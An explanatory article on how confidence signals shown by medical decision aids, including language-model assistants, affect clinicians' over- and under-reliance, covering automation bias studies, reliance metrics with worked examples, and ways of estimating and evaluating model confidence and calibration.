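# How displayed confidence affects clinicians' deference to medical decision aids

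## What deference and displayed confidence are

A medical decision aid is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a patient, but leaves the decision to the clinician. Examples include software that prints a suggested reading beside the heart tracing on an electrocardiogram, prescribing systems that warn when two drugs interact, and programs that mark suspicious areas on a mammogram (a breast X-ray). Clinicians now also describe cases to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and receive a diagnosis in ordinary prose.

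All of these aids are sometimes wrong, so clinicians who use one must decide for each patient how much weight to give its answer. Many aids display a confidence signal, such as a percentage next to the diagnosis or the word "probably" in a sentence. Experiments are needed to determine whether such signals lead clinicians to follow good advice and resist bad advice, and those experiments depend on a few terms.

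### Fixed displays and conversational assistants

A fixed display presents one output per case. The output usually comes from a classifier, a program that sorts a case into one of several categories and computes a score for each. The clinician sees the chosen category, sometimes with its score, and any colleague who opens the same case sees the same thing. She cannot ask for reasons or add a finding that the program lacked. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, noted that automated recommendations typically come without the back-and-forth of a conversation between physicians and without any indication of uncertainty.

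A conversational assistant is a decision aid that uses a large language model to answer questions and follow-ups in free text. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested one with 70 American physicians and written case descriptions. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 long written instructions but no further training. The physician and the model each worked out likely diagnoses and next steps. The model then combined the two analyses, marking where they agreed and disagreed and briefly critiquing each candidate diagnosis. The physician could discuss any part of the result with the model. Physicians scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using conventional resources alone.

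Some physicians, though, used the free-text assistant much like a fixed display. Of the 43 who gave their own answer first, 14 typed nothing beyond the required input, and all 14 still changed their answers after reading the output.

### Deference, over-reliance and under-reliance

An invented patient, a man of 58, comes to an emergency department with breathlessness and chest pain. One of five diagnoses explains his symptoms: pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung), pneumonia, heart attack, heart failure or pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). His clinician thinks pneumonia is the most likely, at 40%. She gives pulmonary embolism 30% and divides the remaining 30% among the other three. Her decision aid's diagnosis is pulmonary embolism. The aid has been right 73% of the time across many earlier patients with the same symptoms.

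If she now changes her diagnosis to pulmonary embolism because the aid named it, she defers. Deference means adopting the aid's answer in place of one's own judgement, whether or not that answer is right. If the man has an embolism, deferring has corrected her mistake. If he has pneumonia, she has given up a correct diagnosis through over-reliance, which means following wrong advice. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as she would if she stayed with pneumonia and the man had an embolism. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) cites the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called these errors "misuse" and "disuse".

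If the clinician always deferred to this aid, she would be right for 73 patients in 100 and over-reliant for the other 27. If she never deferred, she would gain nothing from having it. To do better than either policy, she has to tell the aid's correct answers from its wrong ones.

Gaube and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each, with diagnostic advice that was wrong for two of them. Among the radiologists, 28% got both of those cases wrong, as did 42% of the other physicians. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI system or an experienced radiologist made no significant difference to accuracy, even though the radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as poorer. Physicians can evidently think less of an aid's advice without following it less. However, nobody read the images without advice, so it is unclear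 which errors the advice caused and which the physicians would have made unaided.

Under-reliance is harder to identify. In a trial that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it 74%, and the model on its own 92%. The physicians with access could have scored below the model because they rejected good suggestions or because they never got them from the model. Everett and colleagues mention lack of skill in prompting the model as a proposed explanation.

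### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, so the user adopts the aid's errors. Some medical writers call this tendency "deference", as in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation. Deference is worth distinguishing from automation bias, because a clinician can check an aid's output carefully and then be right to defer to it.

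The phrase "automation bias" comes from aviation. By the 1990s flight computers were calculating routes and diagnosing faults as well as flying the aircraft, and a group of psychologists working with NASA's Ames Research Center studied how this affected flight crews' vigilance. The phrase appears in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), although Alberdi and colleagues credit it to a simulator study of pilots that the same group published in 1998. In the 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

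Those errors come in two types. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. The clinician makes this error if she gives the man with chest pain blood thinners because the aid wrongly said he had a clot. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. She makes this error if she prescribes him penicillin despite a recorded allergy because no alert appeared.

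Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick, watching gauges and following a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. On average, students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Over the whole session, students with the aid still gave more correct responses, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it.

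The students in that experiment estimated the aid's accuracy at about 82%, when it was 94%. They still followed its wrong advice, which suggests that knowing in general that an aid can be wrong does little to protect people from its errors.

Studies in medicine found a similar mix of benefit and harm. In *Automation bias*, a review focused on healthcare, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) observed that most research shows better overall performance with decision support, but that the new errors it introduces often go unrecognised. The closest medical counterpart to Skitka's experiment is *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, by Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017). They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for fictitious patients, and included one harmful drug in each scenario. Without alerts, the students missed the harmful drug in 49% of scenarios.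 With a correct alert, they missed it in 8%. When the system flagged a safe drug but not the harmful one, they missed the harmful drug in 78% of scenarios and dropped the safe one in 64%, compared with 7% without alerts. The program included a reliable drug reference, and the students had been told to double-check the alerts against it.

Qualified doctors make commission errors too. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, a randomised trial, found that 30% of residents (doctors in specialist training) shown a heart tracing with a wrong computer reading recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of those shown the tracing without that reading. The trial used a single tracing, so the size of the effect means little. The more useful finding is that the wrong reading changed what the residents recommended without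 changing how they interpreted the tracing, so a study that records only diagnoses can miss the harm.

*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom software had labelled with one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The label was wrong for 89 of them. Physicians left 36 of those errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received inappropriate blood-thinning treatment as a result.

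Complacency does not explain all deference. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found complacency in both novices and experts, mostly when several tasks compete for attention, and found that simple practice does not cure it. But Alberdi and colleagues, who studied software that marks possible cancers on mammograms, saw readers make more errors on some cases even when those readers said they mistrusted the software. They describe several ways readers can make omission errors without handing their judgment over to the software. For example, a reader who has learned that the software marks nearly every cancer, along with many harmless spots, has good reason to search less closely where there is no mark. Explaining away false marks also leaves her less time for the rest of the image.

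Omission errors also limit what displayed confidence can do. A percentage or hedge qualifies something the aid has put on the screen, so when the aid has flagged nothing, there is often no output to qualify.

### The forms of displayed confidence

Displayed confidence is any signal of how sure the aid is that the user can see. For the man with chest pain it might take any of these forms:

| Form | What the clinician might see |
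|---|---|
| Number | "Pulmonary embolism, 85%" |
| Colour | A green bar beside the diagnosis, where a less certain answer would have an amber one |
| Label | "High confidence" |
| Hedge | "This may be a pulmonary embolism" |
| Tone | "This is a pulmonary embolism. Order the scan now." |
| Explanation | A paragraph on how his fast pulse and swollen calf point to a clot |
| Citation | A link to a guideline on pulmonary embolism |

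Numbers, colours and labels are usually based on a score the program computes. The designer decides how to present that score, including where green turns to amber. A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as "may", "probably" or "I'm not sure, but", and tone is how sure the answer sounds overall. In a conversational assistant, both are part of the text the model generates, and they need not reflect a computed probability. Explanations and citations are there so that the clinician can check the answer, but she may assume the answer is sound simply because it has them.

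An assistant that shows no percentage on the screen still displays confidence, because any sentence it generates is worded with some degree of assurance. NEJM Clinician uses the term "fluency trap" in its summary of a trial that exposed physicians to deliberately flawed ChatGPT advice.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely an aid's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If an aid is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates the aid's right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers have statistical measures for both. Medical papers also use "discrimination" for how well a model separates patients with a disease from those without it.

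An aid can be well calibrated without discriminating between its right and wrong answers, and it can discriminate well without being calibrated. Suppose the chest-pain aid, which is right 73% of the time, printed 73% beside every answer. It would be perfectly calibrated, but the number would not help a clinician tell good advice from bad. If it printed 99% beside every right answer and 95% beside every wrong one, it would discriminate perfectly, but a clinician who took the 95% at face value would be badly misled.

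### Why showing confidence looks like the remedy

The 73% figure is the aid's accuracy over many patients, so the clinician can't use it to tell whether the aid is right about the patient in front of her. Confidence that varies from case to case could help her decide when to check the aid's advice.

An invented example shows how much that might help. Suppose she sees 100 such patients, the aid gives wrong answers for 27 of them, and she has time to check 40 answers thoroughly. If she picks the 40 at random, she will reach about 11 of the wrong answers. But suppose the aid shows high confidence on 60 answers, 6 of them wrong, and low confidence on the other 40, 21 of them wrong. If she checks the 40 low-confidence answers, she will reach 21 of the 27 wrong answers.

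Gaube and colleagues argue from their own data for showing an aid's confidence. Their physicians often followed wrong advice but felt less sure of the diagnosis when they did, so seeing that the aid was uncertain might lead a physician who already had doubts to reject the advice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review of software for planning radiotherapy, also lists displaying uncertainty among possible ways to prevent automation bias.

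The arithmetic works only if the aid's confidence falls when the aid is wrong, and only if the clinician responds to low confidence by checking. An aid can remain confident when it is wrong, with no outward sign of the error. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a usually reliable system that confidently predicts low cancer risk in a case unlike those it was trained on, and a busy clinician who doesn't question the prediction. Displaying a high confidence score beside that prediction would give the clinician another reason not to check it.

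## Measuring whether clinicians defer too much or too little

To test a confidence display, researchers have to count over-reliance and under-reliance separately, which they cannot do from final decisions alone. When a clinician's diagnosis matches the aid's, she may have followed the aid or reached the same diagnosis before she looked at it.

### Own answer, advice, final answer

To tell whether clinicians defer too much or too little, the standard experiment has each clinician answer a case, see the aid's advice, and then give a final answer. The researchers know the correct answer to every case and control which cases come with wrong advice.

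Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, ran a web experiment of this kind with 223 dermatologists, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The aid's advice then appeared on a second slider, and the dermatologist could revise the original rating. The simulated aid was right on 19 images and wrong on five, and the researchers told the dermatologists that it was about 80% accurate. They placed each piece of advice at random between 15 and 25 points from one end of the scale, so the aid's apparent confidence varied but was unrelated to whether its advice was right.

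The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of the scale and outside the middle band from 41 to 60. The 5,352 decisions divide as follows:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 139 | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | 487 | 82 |
| Right | Right | 2,847 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 543 |

Final answers alone overstate how much the aid's advice harmed or helped the dermatologists, because most of the wrong answers after wrong advice, and most of the right answers after right advice, were already wrong or right beforehand. After wrong advice, 625 of 1,115 final answers were wrong, but 543 of those had been wrong before the advice, so it can have made at most 82 answers wrong. After right advice, 2,986 final answers were right, but 2,847 of those had been right before it, so it can have corrected at most 139.

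### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The informative cases are those in which only the clinician or only the aid was right at first. Küper and colleagues used two measures, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, that cover only these cases.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the clinician was first wrong and the aid was right. It is the share of them in which she switched to the aid's answer:

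RAIR = 139 ÷ (139 + 1,245) = 139 ÷ 1,384 = 10.0%

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the clinician was first right and the aid was wrong. It is the share of them in which she kept her answer:

RSR = 487 ÷ (487 + 82) = 487 ÷ 569 = 85.6%

These dermatologists mostly deferred too little. They kept a wrong answer 1,245 times when the aid had the right one, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one 82 times. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, but it would have been 79% if they had copied the aid every time.

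Neither measure is very informative without the other, because a clinician who always defers has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never defers has the reverse. Someone who switched at random in a tenth of these cases would have a RAIR of 10% and an RSR of 90%. With random switching, the two measures add up to 100% whatever the switching rate, so a total above 100% suggests that the clinician defers more often when the aid is right than when it is wrong.

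The dermatologists' total was just under 96%. They switched to the aid's answer in 10% of the cases where doing so would have corrected a wrong answer and in 14% of those where it would have replaced a right one. The scoring explains some of this. A dermatologist who went from 65 to 58 on a malignant lesion went from right to wrong, while one who started at 30 had to pass 60 to be counted as right. The images with wrong advice were also harder, and the dermatologists' first answers were right on 51% of those, compared with 67% of the rest. Still, there is no sign in the counts that they could tell when to switch. They gained slightly from the aid because it was right far more often than it was wrong.

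Dermatologists who said they trusted the system more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, while those with more experience had the opposite. A display that only makes clinicians trust an aid more would probably also raise RAIR and lower RSR, whereas one that helps them choose when to defer should raise one measure without lowering the other.

### Weight of advice

RAIR and RSR register a change only when an answer crosses the line between right and wrong. Weight of advice measures how far the answer moved:

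weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a dermatologist starts at 40, sees advice at 80 and settles on 50, she has moved 10 of a possible 40 points, so the advice has a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. A negative weight means she moved away from it. The formula fails when the advice equals her first answer, because it then divides by zero.

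*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, a weight of about 0.3. It also cites a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI system, where the mean weight was about 0.54. In the dermatology experiment, the mean weight was only about 0.1. It was slightly higher for right advice than for wrong advice, but both averages round to 0.1.

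Researchers often clip extreme values, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide how much people adjusted. The measure also doesn't reflect whether an adjustment changes the diagnosis. A dermatologist who moves from 70 to 83 to match the aid has a weight of 1, even though she already thought the lesion was malignant. Another who moves from 45 to 62 after the same advice has a weight of only 0.45, even though she went from being undecided to thinking the lesion was malignant.

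According to Rosbach and colleagues, giving advice a weight of 0.5 is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's first estimate. But a fixed weight cannot suit every case, because a clinician should move further toward the advice of an accurate aid than that of a poor one, and less far when she has strong grounds for her own view.

### How far advice should move a clinician

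Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, accounts for both. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a benchmark for clinicians who receive advice from an aid of known accuracy.

In the earlier example of the man with chest pain, the clinician considered five possible diagnoses and gave pulmonary embolism a 30% probability and pneumonia 40%. Her aid, which is right 73% of the time, named pulmonary embolism.

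If her percentages are sound, 300 of 1,000 such patients have an embolism, and the aid correctly diagnoses it in 219 of them. It gives a wrong diagnosis for 27% of the other 700, or 189 patients. If those errors fall evenly on the four wrong diagnoses, about 47 of the 189 patients receive the label "pulmonary embolism". The aid therefore diagnoses an embolism in about 266 patients, of whom 219 (82%) have one.

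For any number of options, the rule is:

posterior = p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a) ÷ (n − 1)]

Here *p* is the probability the clinician first gave to the aid's answer (her prior), *a* is the aid's accuracy and *n* is the number of options. The posterior is the probability she should give that answer after seeing the aid's answer. In the example it is 0.30 × 0.73 ÷ (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.27 ÷ 4), or 82%. The probability of pneumonia falls from 40% to about 10%, so she should defer.

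She should not always do so. Suppose she had found strong signs of pneumonia and put its probability at 90%, with only 5% for an embolism. The same advice would raise the probability of an embolism to 36% and lower that of pneumonia to 60%. She ought to take the embolism much more seriously, perhaps by ordering a scan, but pneumonia would still be the better diagnosis.

The benchmark also shows how much a confidence display could help. Suppose the aid's answers at 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, and those at 60% are right 60% of the time. If a clinician initially gave the aid's answer a 30% chance of being right, she should raise that to 97% when the aid displays 95% confidence and to 72% when it displays 60%. Without the display, she can use only the aid's overall accuracy of 73%, so she should move to 82% in both cases.

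The calculation depends on three strong assumptions: the clinician's own percentages are sound, the aid's errors don't favour one wrong diagnosis, and the aid's advice is evidence independent of her own judgement. If the same misleading shadow on an X-ray influenced both of them, the aid's agreement with her should count for less than it does in the formula.

By this benchmark, some of what RAIR counts as under-reliance is sensible. If a dermatologist rates a lesion at 10, treated here as a 10% chance of malignancy, and an aid with 80% accuracy calls it malignant, she should raise her estimate only to 31% and still believe the lesion is benign. If it turns out to be malignant, RAIR counts her decision as wrongly rejecting good advice. But the dermatologists seem to have under-relied by this benchmark too. Moving from 10 to 31 when the advice is displayed as 80 gives the advice a weight of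 0.3, three times their average.

### The accuracy a clinician's behaviour implies

To apply the benchmark, researchers need to know how likely the clinician thought each answer was before and after the advice. Khanna and colleagues collected these probabilities from 257 medical students in China, who answered 15 prescribing questions with five options each. The students divided 100 percentage points among the options, saw advice from GPT-4o and then divided the points again. The questions came from a bank of 817, and GPT-4o answered 73.4% of the bank correctly.

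The payment rule gave students the highest expected pay when they reported the percentages they believed. For each answer, a student earned 2 yuan for putting 100% on the right option, 1.2 yuan for an even split, and nothing for putting 100% on a wrong option.

With both sets of percentages, researchers can use Bayes' rule to work out how accurate the aid would have to be to justify the shift a clinician made. Khanna and colleagues call this implied accuracy. If it is higher than the aid's real accuracy, the clinician has over-relied on the aid, and if it is lower, she has under-relied.

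Suppose the clinician moves from 30% to 85% on pulmonary embolism. Her odds go from 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43, to 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or 5.67, so they have grown by a factor of 13.2. When there are five options, advice from an aid of accuracy *a* should multiply the odds by 4*a* ÷ (1 − *a*). Setting this equal to 13.2 and solving for *a* gives 0.77. The general formula is:

implied accuracy = q × (1 − p) ÷ [q × (1 − p) + (n − 1) × p × (1 − q)]

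where *q* is her final probability for the aid's answer.

A clinician's move from 30% to 85% implies an accuracy of about 77%, four points above the aid's real 73%. Khanna and colleagues illustrate their measure with these same numbers but put the implied accuracy at about 85%. Under their own formula, the clinician would have to move to about 91% to imply that accuracy. Their example therefore makes slight over-reliance look large.

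Small differences between estimates near 0% or 100% can change the measure greatly. A clinician who raises her estimate from 30% to 95% has an implied accuracy of 92%, compared with 77% if she stops at 85%. If she stops at 70%, her implied accuracy is 58%, which is under-reliance even though she has more than doubled her estimate. If she first gave the option a 0% chance, any later increase implies a perfect aid, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero. A few students who entered zeros or hundreds could therefore raise an average considerably. Khanna and colleagues used the measure to compare advice with and without explanations.

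### How physicians fare with wrong advice from a language model

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary references and recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

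Physicians with the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. Their leading diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered reasoning scores by about 23 points in the cases that contained them, and the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by about 29 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the drop among those who read the flawed recommendations may have been larger.

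The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so the gap between its groups reflects not only over-reliance. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis on her own is no worse off after a wrong recommendation, but she still scores below a colleague whose mistake was corrected by a right one. The gap therefore combines the absence of helpful advice with the harm done to physicians who would otherwise have been right. RSR would isolate the harm, but it requires an answer from each physician before the advice. A later trial of 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also used six cases and tested a way to reduce over-reliance.

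Another approach is to ask clinicians to find the errors. In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, the physician Sam Ashoo (2026) describes a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026, in which junior clinicians reviewed medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Thirteen per cent of the clinicians found none, and detection did not improve when the stakes for the patient were higher.

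That very low rate casts doubt on review by a junior clinician as a safeguard. But a detection rate, like RSR, measures only whether clinicians defer too much. Someone who challenged every sentence would catch every hallucination but also reject all the correct information. A clinician who overlooks a false statement also does not necessarily base treatment on it.

### Why some studies find over-reliance and others under-reliance

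Many clinicians don't share the dermatologists' reluctance to switch. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 people in Sweden (33 general practitioners, 148 trainee general practitioners and 78 medical students). Participants had 30 seconds per photograph to decide whether the eardrum was normal, was acutely infected or had fluid behind it without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probability scores from an invented AI system that was right for 18 of the 21.

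When the Swedish participants had been wrong and the system was right, they switched to the right answer in 784 of 1,530 cases, a RAIR of 51%. When they had been right and the system was wrong, they kept their answer in 148 of 322 cases, an RSR of 46%. They therefore deferred about half the time, whether the advice was right or wrong. Their accuracy still rose from 64% to 75%, because the system was usually right. They deferred far more than the dermatologists but were no better at choosing when to defer.

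Some of these switches were unrelated to the advice. The participants diagnosed every image from scratch, and they abandoned a correct answer in 284 (9%) of the cases in which the system had agreed with it. The dermatologists, who could keep their answer by leaving a slider where it was, abandoned a correct one in six of 2,853 cases. Measured deference depends partly on whether participants adjust an earlier answer or give a new one.

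The dermatologists had worked for many years in the specialty they were tested on, while most of Hedman and colleagues' participants were trainees or students. Within the dermatology experiment, more experienced participants also relied less on the aid, so they adopted fewer of its errors but missed some of its corrections. Those with more than five years in the field gained as much accuracy from the aid as the others did.

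Wrong advice cost the experienced Swedish physicians about as many percentage points of accuracy as it did the medical students. On the three images with wrong advice, accuracy fell from 56% to 36% among physicians with at least 11 years of clinical work and from 35% to 17% among the students. The physicians' drop was smaller relative to their starting accuracy.

Individual physicians may differ in their susceptibility to bad advice for reasons other than experience, but Gaube and colleagues gave each radiologist only two X-rays with wrong advice, too few to identify who is susceptible. They found that 28% of radiologists erred on both and another 28% erred on neither, and concluded that some physicians are consistently susceptible. But about 25% would have fallen into each group if every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error on each image.

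**Task difficulty.** Wrong advice does more harm on cases that clinicians find difficult. In Gaube and colleagues' study, some of the largest drops in accuracy came on X-rays with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers are known to miss them. On one easier case, physicians did fairly well whatever the advice. The eardrum images with wrong advice were also difficult, and participants had diagnosed only 41% of them correctly without help, compared with 67% of the others. The same people would probably have shown less over-reliance if the wrong advice had been attached to easy images.

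**Time pressure.** Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The experts abandoned a correct first estimate because of wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts also relied more on the system when short of time.

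In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the AI system's figure had almost as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to move towards a number they have already seen. Some movement towards the system's figure is desirable when the system is accurate, and the experts' overall performance did improve. Time pressure does not always increase deference. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study from outside medicine that found more reliance on automation under time pressure and another that found less.

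The dermatologists' 7% is not directly comparable with an RSR, because the denominators differ. They changed 82 right answers to wrong ones after receiving wrong advice. That is 1.5% of all their decisions, 7% of their decisions with wrong advice, and 14% of the cases in which the advice was wrong but their first answer was right.

**Planted errors.** The errors researchers choose to plant also limit what a study can find. Qazi and colleagues compared flawed advice with error-free advice to reveal harm from following errors. The comparison could not show how much good advice the physicians rejected. Küper and colleagues gave correct advice for 19 of 24 images, so participants had far more opportunities to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. This imbalance affects counts of mistakes, but RAIR and RSR correct for it by dividing by the number of opportunities.

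Errors planted in a trial may be easier or harder to notice than those an aid makes in practice. Physicians may also become suspicious if the aid is wrong in every second case, but stop checking its advice if it is wrong only once a month. A trial can therefore measure the effect of wrong advice without predicting how often clinicians will follow it at work.

Clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing advice have a reason to defend that answer. In Gaube and colleagues' study, physicians saw the advice along with the X-ray, before forming their own view, and the researchers suggest that this may have led them to look for features that fitted the advice. Many real displays also show the advice alongside the case, so an experiment that first asks for the clinician's own answer may underestimate over-reliance on those displays.

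Gaube and colleagues proposed that physicians might rely less on wrong advice if they received advice only when they asked for it. In a study by Qazi and colleagues, physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, but those offered flawed recommendations still did much worse.

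## Deciding whether a confidence estimate is good enough to show

A percentage beside a diagnosis helps a clinician decide what to check only if it tends to be lower when the diagnosis is wrong. A classifier already computes a score for each category, so the designer of a fixed display can test that score. If the aid uses a language model, which produces sentences, the designer first has to find a way to get a confidence score from it.

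### Four ways to estimate a language model's confidence

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a designer can take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 100%. If the model gives A 45%, B 15%, C 10% and D 5%, with the rest spread over other tokens, the confidence in A is 45 ÷ 75, or 60%. This requires almost no extra computation, but the supplier has to make the probabilities available. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) obtained them for four models but not for GPT-5, whose interface does not provide them.

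Token probabilities are harder to interpret in free text. The probability of one diagnosis is split among phrases such as "pulmonary embolism", "PE" and "a clot in the lung", so each phrase has a lower probability than the diagnosis itself. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, found that specialised medical vocabulary makes this problem worse. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) cites evidence that token probabilities also become less reliable after developers train a model on human ratings of its answers, a standard step in making a chatbot. Nor is the probability of a word the same as pre-test probability, the patient's chance of having the disease before any test result, as Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) warn in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*.

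A designer can also ask the model to rate its own confidence. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had each model answer a question, then sent a second prompt asking it to rate that answer from 0 to 100. This takes one short extra query and works with any model. But the rating is also generated text, and nothing ties it to the probabilities behind the answer. Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, questions with the correct option removed. The only acceptable reply was that the information was insufficient, which the model gave 24% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 99.8%, while its token probabilities averaged 65.7%.

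Another way to estimate confidence is to run the same question several times, since most models choose tokens with some randomness and their answers can vary. If seven runs out of ten produce the answer "pulmonary embolism", the confidence is 70%. Ten runs take about ten times as much computation as one, and software has to recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used agreement among runs to measure the confidence of four leading models of their time, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. All four were overconfident, and smaller models were more so.

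Comparing answers from different models can expose a mistake that only one of them makes. If three models are each wrong on 20% of cases and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together on 0.8%. But models that learned from similar text may share misconceptions, and if their errors coincided completely, all three would be wrong together on 20%. The designer also has to pay for three models and send the patient's details to each. Instead of counting matching answers, a designer can have several models rate an answer's accuracy and show the result as a traffic light.

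Ren and colleagues compared 27 versions of the first three methods, 16 of which need access to the model's internal numbers. No approach was best on every kind of case. Some versions of asking the model did better than the others on simulated patients and on real conversations between doctors and patients, but much worse on cases from medical licensing exams. A designer therefore has to test an estimate on the kind of case the aid will handle.

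### Measuring calibration and discrimination

In the earlier example of 100 patients with chest pain, the aid showed high confidence on 60 answers, 6 of them wrong, and low confidence on 40, 21 of them wrong. Suppose the screen shows "high" as 95% and "low" as 70%.

Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. To compute it, researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group, and weight each gap by the group's share of all answers:

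expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group size ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The high-confidence answers were right 90% of the time and the low-confidence ones 47.5% of the time, so the error is 0.60 × |0.90 − 0.95| + 0.40 × |0.475 − 0.70| = 0.03 + 0.09 = 0.12. The aid's stated confidence differs from its accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

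Pairing each of the 73 right answers with each of the 27 wrong ones gives 1,971 pairs. In 54 × 21 = 1,134 pairs, the right answer has high confidence and the wrong one has low confidence. In another 723, both have the same confidence. The AUROC is therefore (1,134 + 723 ÷ 2) ÷ 1,971, or 0.76.

The same aid could print other numbers:

| What the aid prints | Calibration error | AUROC | Wrong answers among the 40 with the lowest confidence |
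|---|---|---|---|
| 73% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | About 11, as with a random choice |
| 95% on 60 answers, 70% on 40 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 21 |
| 90% on the same 60, 47.5% on the same 40 | 0 | 0.76 | 21 |
| 99% on right answers, 95% on wrong ones | 0.26 | 1.00 | 27 |

Printing 73% on every answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help clinicians choose which patients to check. The second and third rows differ only in the numbers on the screen. A designer who knows how often each group of answers is right can correct the calibration by labelling each group with that rate. This does not improve discrimination, because the same answers stay grouped together.

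A designer should therefore look at discrimination first. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, there is little point in showing a confidence level for each case, however well calibrated it is. If the AUROC is clearly higher, the useful figure is the number of errors the clinician would find in the time she has for checking, which is given in the last column.

### Overconfidence in medical language models

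On ordinary exam questions, the best-calibrated models state a confidence fairly close to their accuracy. Boie and colleagues gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a bank of Indian medical entrance exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error (0.060), followed by GPT-5 (0.063), and GPT-4o had the highest (0.127). Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, at 90.4%, but ranked fifth on calibration because it was overconfident.

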